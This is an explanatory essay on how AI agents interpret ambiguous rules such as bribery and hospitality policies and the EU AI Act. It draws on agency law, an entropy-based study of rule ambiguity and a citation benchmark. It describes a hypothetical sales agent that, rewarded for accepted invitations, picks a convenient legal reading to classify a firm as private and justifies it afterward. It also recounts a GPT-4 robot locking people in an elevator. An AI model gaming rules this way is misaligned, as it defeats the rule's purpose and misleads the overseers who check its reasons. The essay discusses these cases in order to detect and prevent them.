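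Some decisions belong to a human regardless of what the agent calculates, because the agent has no authority to make them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines this problem through agency law, the law about people who act on behalf of others. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks what limits the instruction implies and when the agent must seek the user's consent. Agency law requires agents to stay within the authority they have received and sometimes to ask for clarification. An instruction to arrange a dinner does not authorize an agent to accept a legal risk for the company, or to concede in writing that a client is part of a foreign state.

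The agent should hand over enough for the person to decide without repeating the research. For the clinic's order, it could write:

> We need to decide on the clinic's order by noon on Thursday. Our license rule covers bodies that the state controls. The state owns 30 percent of the clinic, according to the company register on December 1, 2026. I couldn't find out who appoints the directors, which would probably settle the question. I put the chance of state control at about 10 percent. The clinic may run short of filters if we wrongly refuse, but we break the license rule if we wrongly sell. I have reserved the stock and asked the clinic for its articles of association. Unless someone decides sooner, I will keep the order on hold and tell the clinic why.

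The message includes the rule, the evidence and its date, the missing fact, the consequences of each possible error, and what will happen if nobody replies. If it said only "Status unclear, please advise," the reader would have to work these out.

Referring unclear cases to a person works less well when there are many of them. Kolt warns that monitoring may fail with agents that act at great speed and scale. A compliance officer who receives 300 referrals a day will probably start approving them unread. Many of those cases may depend on the same undefined word, so an agent can group them and ask one question, such as whether a minority shareholder with a veto "controls" a company.

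### Measuring how many ways a rule can be read

Developers can look for ambiguous words in a rule before an agent uses it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study, measured how much reasonable readers disagree about rules for AI systems. In its opening example, GPT-4 played an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's rule against letting humans come to harm. After learning that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later interpreted "harm" differently under the same rule and released them, because holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

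For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the 2023 constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats between people and chatbots, and asked a panel of five open models whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule. They measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = –Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gave answer *y*. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 if all five judges agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. An even split would give the maximum of 1.

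In a first pass over 1,000 of the conversations, 20 of the 56 rules divided the panel in more than half the cases. Two rules divided it in over 85 percent. One required responses to recognize a right to universal equality, and the other required them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

He and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to tell every judge how to read the rule, using 12 strategies based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. For instance, a judge might have to read the words narrowly, or broadly in light of their purpose. The researchers tried this on the five rules with the most disagreement. Entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy, so guidance generally helped. But the strategies that worked differed between rules, and only a few helped with "humanity's benefit".

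The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each strategy, and a smaller model revised the wording to reduce disagreement among the 12 readings. For the five revised rules, average entropy on the 5,000 conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Some of that fall probably came from weakening the rules. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the revision only forbids responses that "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe satisfies the revision but arguably breaks the original, so judges can agree more because the new rule demands less. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers accept that a rule read more consistently may no longer match its writer's intent. The 12 readers were also the same model given 12 different prompts, so different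 models might still disagree about the revised rules.

A company could use the same method on a gifts policy that covers "government-affiliated" firms. It would have a model classify its customers under several readings of that phrase, then define the phrase more precisely wherever the readings give different results. The company should aim for a clearer policy rather than the lowest possible entropy, because a policy that declared every firm private would have zero entropy.

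Following the majority reading can also be unsafe when entropy is low. If a customer is public under one reading in 12, entropy is only 0.41. But if each reading were equally likely to prevail in court, the customer would have an 8 percent chance of being public, about 20 times the threshold in the hospitality example.

### Who chooses the reading

Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" to mean research on designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. They accept that law is often ambiguous and contested, but point out that any rules written in ordinary language have this problem, including those that AI companies write for their models. Legal systems at least have tools to deal with it, such as precedent, principles of interpretation, and rules about who may change the rules.

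These tools don't always produce one answer, so somebody has to make choices before an agent acts. The choices Kolt and colleagues list include which method of interpretation to use and which country's law to apply. That could be the country where the system runs, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide.

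An agent free to choose its own reading can choose the convenient one. Suppose a developer rewards a sales agent for every invitation that a client accepts. The agent plans to invite a manager from the invented grid company to a football match, and it finds *Galette*, which treats a corporation that pays its own debts as separate from the state. It records the company as "private" and buys the tickets. The citation is accurate, but *Galette* is about immunity from lawsuits, and the relevant rule is about bribery. Even if nobody tells the agent to cheat, training that rewards completed tasks may favor whichever reading lets the task go ahead.

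Kolt and colleagues discuss a similar risk, that AI systems may follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They also warn that letting systems decide which laws to follow, even to avoid unjust ones, could "erode the rule of law itself". But they note that an AI system that exploits loopholes might not differ much from a lawyer who does so for a client. This is only partly reassuring, because a lawyer has to persuade a judge, usually against an opponent, whereas an agent's classification can take effect without anyone else seeing it.

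Requiring the agent to give reasons would help people check its work. Kolt and colleagues favor this because courts and government agencies have to justify many of their decisions. But they add that current methods of explaining a model's output often fail to capture the real reasons for it. The sales agent could have made its decision first and cited *Galette* afterward to justify it.

Developers should test what the agent does as well as what it says. They can give it two tasks that apply the same bribery policy to the same company. In one, the user wants to entertain the company's manager, and in the other, the user wants to report a competitor for entertaining the same manager. If the agent calls the company private in the first task and public in the second, its classification depends on the user's interests. One way to prevent this is to have a separate model classify the company from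 the rule, the facts and the date, without seeing the task.

An employer can still make the convenient choice in advance, for every case, by giving its agent the narrowest plausible definition of "official." The agent can't correct this by itself, so the people who write the rule must correct it.

### What rule writers can do

Legislators and the lawyers who write company policies can prevent many disputes over status by listing the bodies that a rule covers. An agent then only has to look up a name, and ordinary software can do that more reliably than a language model. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on formatting legal citations according to a 500-page American manual. Working from memory, the models got between 23 and 51 percent exactly right. Giving them the rules raised accuracy to only 63 percent. When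 a model only extracted the parts of each citation and a conventional program applied the rules, accuracy reached 85.5 percent.

The test was strict, since a wrong typeface counted as an error, and the models mostly ran without extended reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the models understand law. But the same division of work suits a list of institutions. A model can identify the company in a messy email, and a program can check its registration number against the list.

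Lists go out of date. One that named every company with a federal stake in mid-2026 would have been incomplete by October. So a list needs a date, someone responsible for updating it, and a rule for bodies not on it. If unlisted bodies always count as private, a government can escape a rule for public bodies by setting up a new company.

A rule can also name an office to decide doubtful cases. An agent that finds no decision on a company can then request one instead of predicting how a court would rule. The office should be independent of the institutions it classifies and should publish its decisions. Those decisions should be binding and include reasons, unlike the Federal Trade Commission staff's reply about the foreign pension corporation.

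Sometimes the rule doesn't need to mention status. The engineering company could set one hospitality limit for every client's employees. Its agent would then never have to classify a client, but the company could no longer take employees of clearly private clients to football matches.

The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. Article 27 requires certain organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. According to *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the Act, the duty covers "bodies governed by public law, or private entities providing public services". A charity that runs publicly funded schools and uses AI to select pupils is therefore covered whether or not it is a public body. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, the duty also applies to any organization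 that uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices, so even a wholly private bank is covered if it uses AI for either purpose.

The term "public services" is also unclear. The Act's preamble gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples but does not mention electricity, so the grid company's position is uncertain. Wording that avoids the question of status helps most when an organization's ownership is mixed but its work is familiar, as with a school.

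Article 27 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were delayed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that CEN and its electrical counterpart missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The amendment did not change which organizations Article 27 covers, but it lets them reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. A model that learned the Act before July 2026 would give the wrong start date.

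Status also matters under another article of the amended Act. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. But systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A charity with an older admissions system may therefore need to know whether the charity is a public authority. If its agent can't tell, the agent can schedule the compliance work to finish before August 2030, which meets the deadline under either classification.
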